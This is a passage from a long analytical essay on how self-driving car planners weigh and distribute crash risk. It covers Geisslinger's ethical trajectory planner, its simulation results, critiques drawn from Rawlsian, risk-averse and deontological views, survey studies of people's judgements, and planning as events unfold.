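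Ignoring probability is also awkward because the bell curves in the planner's predictions never quite reach zero. In principle, a collision that almost certainly won't happen can therefore set the value of the whole term.

The inequality term has a different problem. Suppose a cyclist has a risk of 0.08 and a passenger has a risk of 0.02. The average is 0.05 and the difference is 0.06, so their sum is 0.11. If the car raised the passenger's risk to 0.08 without making the cyclist any safer, the average would rise to 0.08, but the difference would fall to zero, so the sum would fall to 0.08. If the worst possible harm is the same either way, the planner will choose the lower sum and endanger the passenger for nobody's benefit.

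Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. In this formula, raising the safest person's risk improves the planner's score whenever the weight on inequality is more than half the weight on average risk, however many people there are. Equal weights are well over that limit.

Geisslinger later used an online survey to find weights. Each of its nine questions described two people and offered two ways of dividing risk between them. He excluded respondents who had answered too fast to have read the questions, which left 247, mostly young men and mostly from Germany. Their answers implied average weights of about 0.53 for average risk, 0.12 for inequality and 0.35 for worst harm. These weights avoid levelling down because the weight for inequality is less than half the weight for average risk. For the three cyclists, they favour trajectory 1 at either exponent, whereas equal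 weights favour the other trajectory at an exponent of 7.

### Blame as a discount

Published versions of the responsibility term differ. One preprint by Geisslinger and colleagues prints the last term of the equation as w_B · J_B, the same as the first. As printed, the two terms cancel, and the cost no longer includes average risk. This is clearly a misprint, since the accompanying text describes a discount for responsibility, and the version they posted in July 2022 has J_R in that place.

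Even in the correct version, the responsibility discount can be larger than the risk it is supposed to reduce, because the first term divides each person's risk by the number of road users and the responsibility term does not. Suppose the third cyclist on trajectory 1 ran a red light and has an *r* of 0.5. The average risk is 0.04 and the discount is 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04, so the total is zero. If the car raised that cyclist's risk to 0.20, the average would be 0.08 and the discount 0.10, for a total of −0.02. On these two terms alone, the planner would score better by driving closer to the cyclist.

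The designers wanted to rule this out. Geisslinger recognises the danger in his thesis and also divides the responsibility term by the number of road users. The cyclist's risk then always adds to the total, because *r* is always less than 1, so the planner never targets the cyclist. In the example, that risk gets half the usual weight. The total is now about 0.027 at the lower risk and 0.047 at the higher one, so the planner keeps the car away from the cyclist.

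To assign blame, the planner works out the area that each road user could reach both physically and legally. If a collision would happen outside a cyclist's area, the cyclist must have broken a rule to get there, so the planner assigns them a value for *r*. A driver who runs into the car from behind is also responsible. Motorists get a small value however they drive, because their vehicles bring more danger to the road.

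This is a reasonable compromise between ignoring the fact that someone ran a red light and disregarding that person's safety. It may also discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of cars that they know will stop. But the car can't detect everything that is going on, so a driver who swerves to avoid an undetected person will look reckless, as will a pedestrian who runs into the road to escape an attacker. The designers left the values of *r* for different offences to later research.

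### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner, with all the weights equal, in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which did not account for risk.

The researchers compared the 100 highest risks in each group of road users. The ethical planner exposed the car to about the same risk as the selfish one, and exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. The simulated accidents were weaker evidence that the ethical planner protects others, because the two planners did similar amounts of harm to people outside the car. The researchers attributed this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

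In the thesis, Geisslinger repeated the test with the survey weights and added planners that each used only one principle. The table shows the total harm from all the simulated accidents, where 1 is the greatest possible harm to one person.

| Planner | To the car | To others | Of which pedestrians, cyclists and similar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
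| Inequality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Mixture, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

The mixture and the planner that minimises only average risk both did less than half as much harm to vulnerable road users as the selfish planner, so nearly all the protection came from counting pedestrians and cyclists at all. Adding the two fairness terms led to 0.08 less harm to vulnerable road users and 0.31 more harm in total than minimising average risk alone. Both differences are smaller than one serious casualty in 2,000 scenarios, so they could easily be chance.

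The inequality term can have a larger effect than this when it has more weight. Used on its own, it reduced harm to vulnerable road users to 0.89, but the car suffered 5.42 more harm than under average risk alone. Surprisingly, the worst-harm planner, which is meant to protect whoever would be worst off, did more than three times as much harm to vulnerable road users as average risk alone did. It ranks options only by how severe a collision would be, so it will accept a likely crash to avoid a very unlikely one that would be slightly worse.

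The risk ceiling made a bigger difference than the fairness terms. Adding a ceiling to the mixture reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00 at the best setting, 0.00001. A ceiling ten times stricter raised it to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this to the other vehicles in the simulation following fixed paths whatever the car does, so a car that slows down or stops may get hit.

For the same reason, neither test included the responsibility principle, since it makes no sense to blame a driver approaching from behind for a collision if that driver cannot brake. The risk model also covered only uncertainty about where other people would go, not errors in detecting them. The scenarios are much harder than ordinary traffic, and the winning planners in a 2023 competition on the same platform solved between 36% and 50% of them. Researchers can use the tests to compare planners, but not to estimate how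 many people any of them would hurt on a real road.

### Principles that disagree

*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the planner in 2023 and, later that year, a two-page criticism of it, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023). Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise the criticism as saying that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context, and that some of them can directly oppose each other.

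The second complaint is true, as the example of the three cyclists shows. But most decisions involve conflicting considerations, and weights are a way to settle the conflict. Geisslinger defends mixing the principles by pointing out that each goes badly wrong on its own. Minimising average risk can put all the danger on one person. Minimising inequality can mean choosing certain, maximal harm for two people over a 10% chance of a slight injury to one of them, because the two certain harms are equal. Minimising the worst harm can mean choosing certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 to two people over a 50% chance of a harm of 1.0 to each. He adds that ethical theories are supposed to be internally consistent, while engineers try to improve on what already exists.

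This is a fair reply to anyone who wants a single principle, but a mixture can still have the faults of the principles it combines. With equal weights, it is still open to the levelling-down objection.

The complaint about context is harder to answer, and maximin is probably the clearest example. Rawls used it to choose principles of justice for a whole society, where the "worst-off" are the people with the poorest prospects in life. In the planner, the worst-off are whoever would be hurt most in a collision within the next two seconds.

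The philosopher Derek Leben proposed a similar approach in 2017, which Feldhaus (2026) reconstructs in *On Rawlsian Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*. For each manoeuvre, the car estimates everyone's chance of survival and finds the lowest. It then picks the manoeuvre whose lowest chance is highest. If two manoeuvres tie, it compares the next-worst-off person in each, a rule known as *leximin*.

Suppose swerving gives the passenger a 40% chance of survival and each of two pedestrians 99%, while staying in the lane gives the passenger 95% and each pedestrian 45%. The lowest chance is 40% if the car swerves and 45% if it stays, so Leben's car stays, even though the expected number of deaths is 1.15 rather than 0.62. If staying gave each pedestrian a 40% chance instead, the lowest chances would tie. The next-lowest would be 99% for swerving and 40% for staying, so the car would swerve. The number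 of people in danger therefore affects the car's choice only when there is a tie.

Geoff Keeling objects that Rawls would not have used maximin here. Rawls thought it suitable only under special conditions, when people choose basic principles without knowing their own place in society. By the time someone applies those principles to a particular case, the veil of ignorance has lifted. Feldhaus accepts that Leben misreads Rawls in several ways but thinks a Rawlsian approach to cars is still worth developing. That seems right, since a rule might be good even if Rawls never meant it for traffic, but Leben then needs his own argument for it.

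Keeling's other main objection is that Leben's rule gives too much weight to the claims of the worst-off. If a car must choose between one passenger's death and lifelong injuries to pedestrians, the rule requires it to save the passenger, however many pedestrians would be injured.

Leben replied that such cases are highly improbable, and that he would always rather be one of the injured pedestrians than the dead passenger. Feldhaus answered that not everyone would, giving the example of an Olympic athlete who would spend the rest of their life in bed or in a wheelchair. Even people who share Leben's preference can reject his rule. Behind a veil of ignorance, with one passenger and ten pedestrians, each person must choose between a 9% chance of dying and a 91% chance of a lifelong injury. Someone can consistently think death is worse and still choose the 9% chance of dying.

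The reply about improbability does not help much either. Leben's rule compares chances of survival, so even a slight difference between the lowest ones can settle the choice, whatever happens to everybody else. Geisslinger's planner is more moderate in this respect, because its worst-harm term is one of several and the others can outweigh it.

### Risk from the other side

Tolksdorf and colleagues make a different criticism of the planner, that it calculates risk only from the car's point of view. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes a slower vehicle through the other driver's blind spot and then cuts in. The planner has the car's exact path, so it may rate the manoeuvre as safe. The other driver doesn't know what the car is about to do, and is more likely to react badly.

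The claim that the planner accounts for no such asymmetries is fair about uncertainty but too strong about injuries. The planner's injury model already assigns very different harms to a cyclist and a truck driver in the same collision.

Their own planner estimates how predictable the car's movements are to others. In one scenario, the car has to merge into a line of traffic. It accelerates into a narrow gap between the first two vehicles when the other drivers can predict it well, and slows down to take a larger gap further back when they can't.

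The "collective" car, which weighed its own risk and other people's equally, took on 7.5 to 8.7% more risk than the "egoistic" one and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%. These percentages have different baselines, so they can't be meaningfully subtracted. The combined risk cost is a better test, and by that measure the collective car did as well as the egoistic one or better. An "altruistic" car, which considered only the risk to others, did worst. It put itself in considerable danger without consistently making other people safer.

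The collective cost has no term for inequality and gives no extra weight to the worst-off. Much of the apparent fairness comes from including other people's risk in the sum, as in Geisslinger's simulations.

### Whether the utility function is now fair

The designers have put fairness into the function itself, in the sense that the inequality term changes the function's form. The term compares one person's risk with another's, which a plain sum cannot do, whatever weights it gives to individual people.

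Strictly speaking, though, a planner with an inequality term no longer uses a utility function over outcomes. Suppose a car must hit one of two people and both would suffer equally. It can hit the first, hit the second, or choose at random. The random choice still ends with one of them hit, so any utility function that gives the two outcomes the same number must rate all three options the same. The planner instead rates the random choice best, because it splits the risk equally, while the other two options put all the risk on one person.

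The economist Peter Diamond used a case like this against Harsanyi in 1967. Many people prefer the random choice because it gives both potential victims a chance of being spared. But this preference breaks the independence axiom, which requires that a random choice between two equally good options be no better than either option. A defender of utility functions can count the fairness of the choice as part of the outcome, so that being hit after a fair draw is less bad than being hit because the planner selected you. This is consequentializing again, and it works, but the value of a crash then depends on how the planner chose as well as on who was hurt.

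Geisslinger and colleagues wanted the weights to come from a consensus among all road users, and used equal ones only as an example. Equal weights mean very little when the terms differ so much in size. In the thesis simulations, the car's average risk under the mixed planner was about 0.00003, while a harm score can be as high as 1. The survey doesn't provide that consensus. Respondents disagreed widely, and Geisslinger himself calls the average of their answers a compromise.

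Agreeing that people should be treated equally would not be enough either. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) argues that "equal" treatment can mean several things, and that impartiality needs further rules before it can guide a decision. Minimising average risk, equalising risk and choosing at random are all impartial between the three cyclists, but they can lead to different trajectories.

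Designers can set a limit on risk instead of a rate for trading it against progress. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, train driving software to make as much progress as it can while keeping a measure of risk, adapted from Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, below a threshold. During training, a multiplier on this measure rises when the software exceeds the threshold, so nobody has to choose the multiplier by hand. Somebody still has to choose the threshold, which determines the multiplier.

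Whether the shares are fair also depends on the period they cover. The planner compares risks within a single scene. A car that put all the danger on one randomly chosen person each time would look very unfair by this measure, though over a year everyone might bear about the same risk. More worryingly, the measure can miss small inequalities that add up. If 10,000 cars pass a cyclist in a year and each moves a risk of one in 100 million from its passenger to the cyclist, the inequality in any one scene is almost too small to measure, but the cyclist takes on an extra risk of one in 10,000 over the year.

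## When the consequences are uncertain

A cyclist's extra risk of one in 10,000 is only an estimate, like every other probability that a planner multiplies by a harm. A planner, or the people who program it, can be uncertain in three ways:

- *Chance*: the planner knows how likely each outcome is, but not which one will happen. On Goodall's bridge, it might know that the bus has a 10% chance of returning to its lane.
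- *Doubt about the model*: the probabilities may be wrong, because a sensor misread the scene or because nobody listed the outcome that is about to happen.
- *Ignorance of distant consequences*: nobody can say what a pedestrian who survives will do in 40 years' time, or what their grandchildren will do.

The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 is an example of a faulty model. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, summarise the official investigation. Uber's software detected her about six seconds before the impact, but it kept switching its label for her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown", and never produced a reasonable plan to avoid her. The car could have stopped in three seconds, according to Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?*

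### The best act and the best bet

In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a case that shows how uncertainty complicates the idea of a right choice. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and three drugs to choose from. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot find out which is which.

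In the *objective* sense of "ought", Jill ought to prescribe the cure, because that would in fact turn out best. But she can't follow that advice, and we would blame her for trying B even if she got lucky. In the *evidence-relative* sense, she ought to do what is best given the information she has, which is to prescribe A.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* assigns a value of 100 to a cure, 90 to partial relief and −100 to death. Drugs B and C then each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while A has 90. Jill should therefore choose A, even though she knows it is not the objectively best drug. This rules out the principle that we should do whatever is most likely to turn out best, since A has no chance of turning out best.

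A car can be in the same position. Suppose it comes round a bend and finds a fallen tree across the road, with a gap at each end. Its sensors show that there is a person in one of the gaps, but not which one. Braking into the tree will cause minor injuries, counted as a harm of 10. Steering for a gap does a harm of 0 if the gap is empty and 100 if it is not, so with even odds each gap has an expected harm of 50. The car should brake, even though steering for the empty gap would have done less harm.

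A consequentialist can consistently hold that braking was the right choice on the evidence and that steering into the gap, which turned out to be empty, would have had a better result. Critics sometimes call this a contradiction, because consequentialists would have the car brake and then condemn the braking for its results, but they are judging the result and not the decision to brake.

A car's choice can be judged by the probabilities its software assigns or by those the evidence supports. Suppose the software gives the left-hand gap a 1% chance of containing the person, when the sensor data support 50%. Steering left is then best by the software's estimates, with an expected harm of 1, but not on the evidence. For cars, the evidence is the better standard, because otherwise a manufacturer could defend almost any crash by pointing to its software's faulty estimates.

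Expected harm deals well with chance because it combines how bad each result would be with how likely it is. Minimizing it means choosing drug A and the tree. The harder cases involve people who dislike risk, unknown probabilities, duties that allow no exceptions, and consequences too distant to predict.

### Disliking risk

Suppose one manoeuvre is certain to give a cyclist a life-changing injury, which has a harm score of 50. Another has a 40% chance of killing the cyclist, which scores 100, and otherwise does no harm. The expected harm scores are 50 and 40, so a car that minimises expected harm takes the second manoeuvre, though many cyclists would prefer the injury to a 40% chance of death.

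The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory on which this preference can be rational. It lets people give the chance of avoiding the worst outcome less weight than its probability. For example, someone who squares that chance treats the 60% chance of escaping unhurt as 36%. The gamble then counts as 64 rather than 40, so the certain injury is better.

A defender of expected harm can reply that the harm assigned to a death was too low. If it were 130 instead of 100, the gamble's expected harm would be 52 and the car would choose the injury. This reply works for cyclists who dislike the gamble because they think death is more than twice as bad as the injury. It doesn't address Buchak's point about people who accept the original numbers and still want to avoid the worst case.

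The better reply is that a fleet faces this choice many times, which makes its total harm predictable. Over 1,000 such choices, always choosing the injury produces a total harm of 50,000, while always gambling produces about 40,000 and is very unlikely to exceed 45,000. A programmer who thinks about the whole fleet therefore has little reason to be cautious about the total. But each cyclist faces the gamble only once, and a predictable total does not help those who die.

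Buchak argued in 2017 that when we decide for someone whose attitude to risk we know, we should use that attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a government that can either reduce air pollution, adding six months to the average life, or reduce fatal traffic accidents, adding three months. Reducing pollution has the larger total benefit and spreads it fairly evenly, but a sufficiently risk-averse person would prefer to reduce accidents because that protects them from a rare catastrophe.

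A car cannot learn a passing cyclist's attitude to risk. Luc Bovens thinks it is reasonable to be more cautious on other people's behalf than they would be themselves, which would make caution the car's default. Surveys do not support such a default, though. The philosopher Yeo asked people to choose between a lower chance of rescuing more people and a higher chance of rescuing fewer. Their preferences varied widely, and surprisingly many were neutral about risk or even sought it. Rescues differ from crashes, but if people disagree this much, the risk neutrality built into expected harm is a defensible compromise.

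### When nobody knows the probabilities

On the bridge, the programmers may know only that the bus has between a 10% and a 70% chance of returning to its lane. If the off-centre crash has a harm score of 150, squeezing past has an expected score between 45 and 135. Hitting the bus has a score of 60, which is inside that range, so the formula no longer determines which option is less harmful.

Philosophers have proposed several ways to decide. Some say that if it is indeterminate which option has the lower expected cost, it is also indeterminate what the car ought to do. Others permit any option that is best on at least one probability in the range, so the car may do either. Andreas Mogensen worries that this rule would allow nearly anything when our knowledge is poor. A more cautious rule judges each option by the worst probability in its range. Under that rule, squeezing past has an expected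 cost of 135, so the car hits the bus.

The cautious rule always gives an answer, which a planner needs, but the lowest value in the range can dominate the decision. If engineers allow for a tiny chance that parked cars pull out without warning, based on a single strange recording, the planner may act as if every parked car were about to do so, and the self-driving car would hardly move in a busy street. Somebody has to decide which possibilities are too far-fetched to include, which is another judgement the formula can't supply.

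As with uncertain severity scores, an imprecise probability affects the decision only if its range includes the break-even point, which here is a 60% chance that the bus returns.

An outcome that nobody listed is a worse problem, because the planner leaves it out of the sum, in effect giving it a probability of zero. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that people can still follow sensible norms based on the possibilities they are aware of, much as Jill can follow norms based on her evidence. For a car, such a norm might be to slow down when an object does not fit any category well.

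Expected harm can handle much of this uncertainty if the software keeps track of the possibilities. Suppose Uber's planner had given "bicycle" a constant probability of one third and set the harm of hitting a cyclist at 100. Carrying on would have had an expected harm of at least 33, compared with perhaps 1 for braking hard on an empty road. The planner could have made this comparison without identifying the object, as long as it kept the possibility of a person in the calculation while the label changed.

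### Absolute duties under risk

If an absolute duty not to kill innocent people covered every act that might kill one, it would forbid driving. Its defenders therefore need a threshold, such as a ban on any act with more than a 10% chance of breaking the duty. The poisoned pills example showed that dividing a risk can bring each part below a threshold. Jackson and Michael Smith showed in 2006 that thresholds also give strange results when risks combine.

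In their example, two skiers on separate slopes are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier. Under your moral theory, you should kill a skier who is doing this on purpose, but must never kill one who is unaware of the danger. Suppose each skier has an independent 6% chance of being unaware. This is below the threshold, so you may shoot each of them separately. But the chance that at least one is unaware is 1 − 0.94 × 0.94, or about 11.6%, which is above the threshold. Killing both with one bullet would therefore be forbidden, although the same people would die for the same reasons.

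A ceiling on a car's total risk has the same flaw. If the ceiling is ten in a million, a car is allowed to overtake two cyclists one after the other at a risk of six in a million each, but not to pass both in a single manoeuvre, where the combined risk is about twelve in a million.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply that the threshold should apply to each potential victim separately. This solves the case of the skiers and would let the car overtake both cyclists at once, but the problem returns if the car passes the same cyclist twice. Michael Huemer adds that a limit for each person forbids exposing one person to a risk of eleven in a million, yet allows a policy that exposes a million people to a risk of nine in a million each, which will probably kill about nine of them.

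Another solution is to drop the threshold and return to expected utility. Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach, among others, suggest that each additional life saved should add less value than the one before, so that the total never exceeds some limit, and that killing an innocent person should have a negative value much larger than that limit. If saving any number of people is worth at most 100 and killing someone counts as −1,000, no number of lives saved justifies an action that is certain to kill someone. But a car may take a risk of up to 10% of killing someone if it would save enough people, and it may make ordinary trips, where the risk is far smaller.

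The drawback is that extra lives add very little to the score once the number saved is large. Suppose the scale stops at 100 and saving ten people already scores 99. A 98% chance of saving a million people then scores at most 98, so saving ten for certain ranks higher. This is a serious objection to the theory in general, but less so for crash software, which is unlikely to face a choice involving a million lives.

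Some deontologists also object that a car arguably wrongs a child if it passes her at high speed with centimetres to spare, even if it happens not to hit her. Expected harm gives this outcome the same score as driving past an empty pavement, because nobody was hurt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describe a reply based on work by Stefánsson and Richard Bradley, who include chances in the outcomes. "Unhurt after serious danger" can then be worse than "unhurt and never in danger". This works, but as with earlier attempts to fit duties into the function, someone has to decide how much worse it is.

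### Consequences nobody can foresee

James Lenman argued in 2000 that if rightness depends on all consequences, we seem to have no idea which choice is right. His objection applies to nearly everything we do, because small acts change which people meet and when they have children, and therefore who will exist in the future. If a car spares one pedestrian rather than another, it also affects which descendants are born, and one of them might cure a disease or start a war. These effects could be far larger than the direct harm from the crash.

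The traditional reply is that the effects of an act die out like ripples in a pond. Lenman thinks this is false because changes in who exists keep spreading. A more promising reply is that the distant effects cancel out in expectation. Picking up a pen with my left hand rather than my right might cause more typhoons over the next thousand years, or fewer. I have no evidence either way, so I can treat both as equally likely and ignore the typhoons.

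Lenman doubts that any principle for assigning equal probabilities is sound enough to rely on here. Hilary Greaves defends such a principle for cases like the pen, where the evidence is perfectly balanced, and calls these *simple* cluelessness. She is more worried about *complex* cluelessness, where we have different evidence on each side and do not know how to weigh it.

A choice between two pedestrians about whom the car knows nothing looks like a case of simple cluelessness, but the choice between two versions of the software may be a case of complex cluelessness. More cautious cars would be slower, which might push some people back to driving themselves and others onto trains. Over several decades this could affect pollution, where people live and how many children they have, and there are arguments in both directions. Even tiny errors in the probabilities would then matter, because a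 change of one in a million in the chance of an event that kills ten million people shifts the expected number of deaths by ten.

One reply is to look for the decision procedure that would be best if everyone used it repeatedly, rather than evaluate single acts. The effects of a general practice may be easier to predict than those of one act, and for cars we can check some of them against crash records. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because crash records don't show a practice's effects over the next century.

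Lenman's objection is more damaging to consequentialism as a complete theory of what is right than to the formula in a car. Nobody knows the distant effects of any crash rule, so the objection is no reason to prefer a different one. An engineer may count only the injuries from the crash itself, but a strict consequentialist still has to explain why those injuries should determine what is right.

### From certain deaths to a pattern of deaths

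The trolley problem has none of this uncertainty, because the bystander knows exactly who will die in either case. Nyholm and Smids, in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), argue that this makes it a poor model for crash software. A programmer deals with risks and has to decide how to handle them in advance, together with many other people. The trolley problem also sets aside who is legally and morally responsible for the danger, which is a central question after a real crash.

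*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel, 2024) reviews this criticism and related ones. Goodall argues that a car's more important task is managing risk, mostly by shifting small amounts of it between road users. The legal scholar Barbara Fried goes further and thinks philosophers should give up the trolley problem. Most harm to strangers in real life comes from ordinary activities, such as driving, that impose a small risk on many people. A principle like "never kill one to save five" gives little guidance about those activities, because nobody knows in advance who will die or whether anyone will.

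In their article on the trolley and the bull bar, Bonnefon and colleagues reply that the dilemma returns across a whole fleet. A bull bar is a metal frame on the front of a car that protects the car but makes an impact worse for a pedestrian. When many drivers fit bull bars, more pedestrians die, even though no driver chose a victim.

Suppose self-driving cars pass between a lorry and a cyclist a billion times a year. On each pass, a car in the middle of the gap has a three-in-100-million chance of killing its passenger and a one-in-100-million chance of killing the cyclist. If the car moves 20 centimetres towards the cyclist, the passenger's risk falls to one in 100 million and the cyclist's rises to two in 100 million.

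| Position | Passenger deaths a year | Cyclist deaths a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the gap | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 20 cm closer to the cyclist | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The shift makes almost no difference to anyone's risk on a single pass, but over a year it saves about 20 passengers and kills about ten more cyclists. With the cars in the second position, the chance that no cyclist dies all year is about two in a billion, so the programmers can be nearly certain that some cyclists will die, even though they don't know who.

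This is a good answer to people who think uncertainty removes the moral question. But the case still differs from the original trolley problem, because the programmers don't know who the victims will be when they decide. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters, and the dispute is sharpest among *contractualists*, who hold that a rule is right if nobody could reasonably reject it.

*Ex ante* contractualists judge a rule by the prospects it gives each person in advance. People often accept a small risk of death for a small benefit, such as when they cycle to a shop because it saves half an hour over walking. A cyclist who also rides in self-driving cars might accept the shift on the same basis, since it lowers the total risk. *Ex post* contractualists judge a rule by what actually happens to people under it. Some cyclists will die, and they have a complaint whatever their chances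 were beforehand. A cyclist who never rides in a car has a complaint on either view, because the shift doubles their risk and gives them nothing in return.

### What people choose when outcomes are uncertain

People's verdicts roughly follow expected harm, in that they depend on both the probability and the severity of a crash. But people also care about things that make no difference to the harm.

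Krügel and the ethicist Matthias Uhl tested how much it matters that the trolley problem's outcomes are certain. They ran three online studies with 1,011 Americans, each of whom judged one case. In the standard version, 92% would divert the trolley towards the single person. When the group of five had a 1% chance of getting out of the way, 91% still would. This counts against the idea that adding any risk completely changes people's judgements. It also suggests that few people want to minimise the chance of a fatal crash regardless of how many it would kill, because leaving the trolley on course had the lower chance of killing anyone.

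The researchers then raised the five people's chance of survival to 20%, 50% and 80%, and the share of participants who would divert the trolley fell gradually. At 80%, staying on course and diverting both lead to one expected death, and 49% of participants would divert. We might expect an even split from people who compare expected deaths and find a tie. But if everyone were minimising expected deaths, the share who would divert should not fall before the tie. At a 50% chance of survival, for example, staying on course would still cause 2.5 expected deaths, while diverting would cause one.

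The third study replaced the trolley with an empty self-driving car that had to endanger either five road workers or one. The single worker had a 1% chance of being in an accident, and the group's chance ranged from 1% down to 0.2%. When the chances were equal, 90% of participants would put the single worker at risk, and that share again fell gradually as the group's risk fell. The answers were almost the same as before even though all the probabilities were smaller, as we would expect if people choose by expected harm.

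Krügel and Uhl studied a more ordinary situation. They asked 1,807 people in Germany to position a self-driving car between two other vehicles. Participants could move the car sideways in 99 steps. The closer the car was to a vehicle, the more likely they were to collide, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position had the lowest overall chance of a crash, but on average people moved the car closer to the vehicle with fewer passengers. A car that minimised expected deaths would also move in that direction.

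They did so even when they imagined being in the self-driving car themselves, which meant accepting a slightly higher risk of their own death. They probably understood this, since 92% of the participants in a follow-up study knew that the middle was safest for the passenger. But the risk was imaginary, and people may be less generous when they buy a real car.

The pattern holds beyond Germany. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, repeated the research with almost 11,000 people in eight countries. In every country, the vast majority weighed the probability of an accident against its severity instead of only minimising the probability. People did not favour cyclists beyond what their greater vulnerability would justify.

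Other results fit expected harm less well. *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas* reports seven studies in which people made different moral judgements about equal increases in risk, such as a rise in the probability of harm from 25% to 50% and a rise from 50% to 75%, which add the same expected harm.

In another experiment, Krügel, Uhl and Bryn Balcombe told some of their 1,138 American participants that, after one of two possible collisions, the car would stop, call the police and record what had happened. Everyone involved in the collision would die either way, but participants changed their minds about which collision the car should choose. A function that counts only casualties can't explain this change.

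People's judgements depart most clearly from minimising expected harm in their preference for staying in the lane. In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) ran two experiments with 1,638 people in total. In the first, a car could make an emergency stop in its lane or swerve, and either could lead to a collision with another road user. Some participants were told the probabilities, and others were told that nobody knew them. Judgements changed considerably with the probabilities when participants knew them, and varied less when they were unknown. People seemed to treat staying in the lane as a reasonable default, even when it did not minimise the expected loss.

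Mobility Lab summarized the result as a preference for staying in the lane "even if more people will die". That is too strong, because it suggests that people ignored the risks, when those who knew the probabilities used them. The preference works more like an extra weight against swerving than an absolute ban on it.

Some of that weight may come from doubts about the scenario. Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, found that people bring their own beliefs about probabilities to trolley cases, and that these beliefs are associated with their choices. Participants who read that swerving is safer may doubt it, and in a real car that doubt would often be justified. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues for braking in a straight line because a car has limited information and because its tyres have limited grip, so using some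 of it to turn leaves less for slowing down. People who appear to reject minimising expected harm may therefore be doing exactly that, with more realistic probabilities than the experiment's.

Doubts about the probabilities are less likely to explain the results of the second experiment, in which participants judged the decision after the car had hit someone. People who learn of a bad outcome tend to judge the decision more harshly and to think the outcome was easier to foresee than it was. Both effects were weaker when the car had stayed in its lane than when it had swerved. On the evidence-relative standard, neither effect should occur, because the collision does not change the evidence the car had when it chose.

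## Fixing the rule in advance and judging as events unfold

A collision cannot change the evidence a car had when it chose, but the seconds before the collision can. A bus that has drifted across the centre line may start to straighten up while the car is still planning. The programmers finished their work long before, so the car may seem stuck with a decision that no longer fits the situation. Whether it is stuck depends on what the programmers fixed. There are three possibilities:

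- An *act* is one manoeuvre, such as hitting the bus head-on.
- A *policy* is a rule that says what to do in every situation that may arise, such as "stay in the lane, but squeeze past if the bus becomes more than 60% likely to return".
- A *standard* is the set of values the car uses to compare outcomes, such as a cost of 60 for hitting the bus and 150 for the off-centre crash.

In the earlier examples, programmers fix the standard and a procedure for applying it, but the car's action depends on what its sensors detect. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Clarity for the Automated Vehicle Ethics Debate* warns that code could "effectively predetermine the actions and outcome" of a split-second crash. Taken literally, this describes a car whose action is fixed in advance, unlike the planners in those examples.

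### The bridge a moment later

When the bus has a 50% chance of returning to its lane, the expected harm is 60 if the car hits the bus and 75 if it squeezes past. If the programmers had fixed the car's action at this point, it would hit the bus whatever happened next.

Now suppose the front wheels of the bus turn back towards its own lane. Of the buses that return, 70% have turned their wheels by this point, and of those that do not return, 30% have. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

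P(returns | wheels turn) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7

Squeezing past now has an expected harm of 0.3 × 150 = 45, so the car squeezes past. Its choice has changed even though its values, 60 and 150, are the same.

Judging as events unfold helps only if the car can still reach the gap it would steer through. At 20 metres per second, a car whose planner runs ten times a second travels two metres between calculations. After a few more calculations, the tyres may not have enough grip to move the car across in time. The planner might then correctly find that squeezing past would have been better, but too late for the car to do it.

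A good planner therefore also has to consider what it will know and still be able to do a moment later. Suppose the car can stay in its lane for an instant and watch the wheels of the bus. Half the time they turn, and the car squeezes past with a loss of 45. Otherwise, the chance that the bus returns falls to 30%, and the car hits the bus with a loss of 60. The expected loss from waiting is 0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 60 = 52.5, which is less than the 60 from deciding at once to hit the bus.

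The second team of programmers scored the off-centre crash at 90, which makes waiting riskier for their car. Squeezing past immediately scores 45, where higher is worse. If the car waits and the gap stays open, its expected score is slightly lower, at 43.5. If the gap closes, the car has to hit the bus, which scores 60. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the gap has a better than 91% chance of staying open.

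### A model for a series of decisions

The partially observable Markov decision process, which Roff wants people to start from, describes this kind of problem. Its simpler relative, the Markov decision process, suits a game like chess, where the program sees the whole board and each move leads to a new position. A car never sees the whole board. On the bridge, the model has these parts:

- *States* are the situations the car might be in, such as "the bus is returning" and "the bus is not returning".
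- *Actions* are what the car can do next, such as braking or steering right.
- *Observations* are sensor readings, such as the angle of the bus's wheels.
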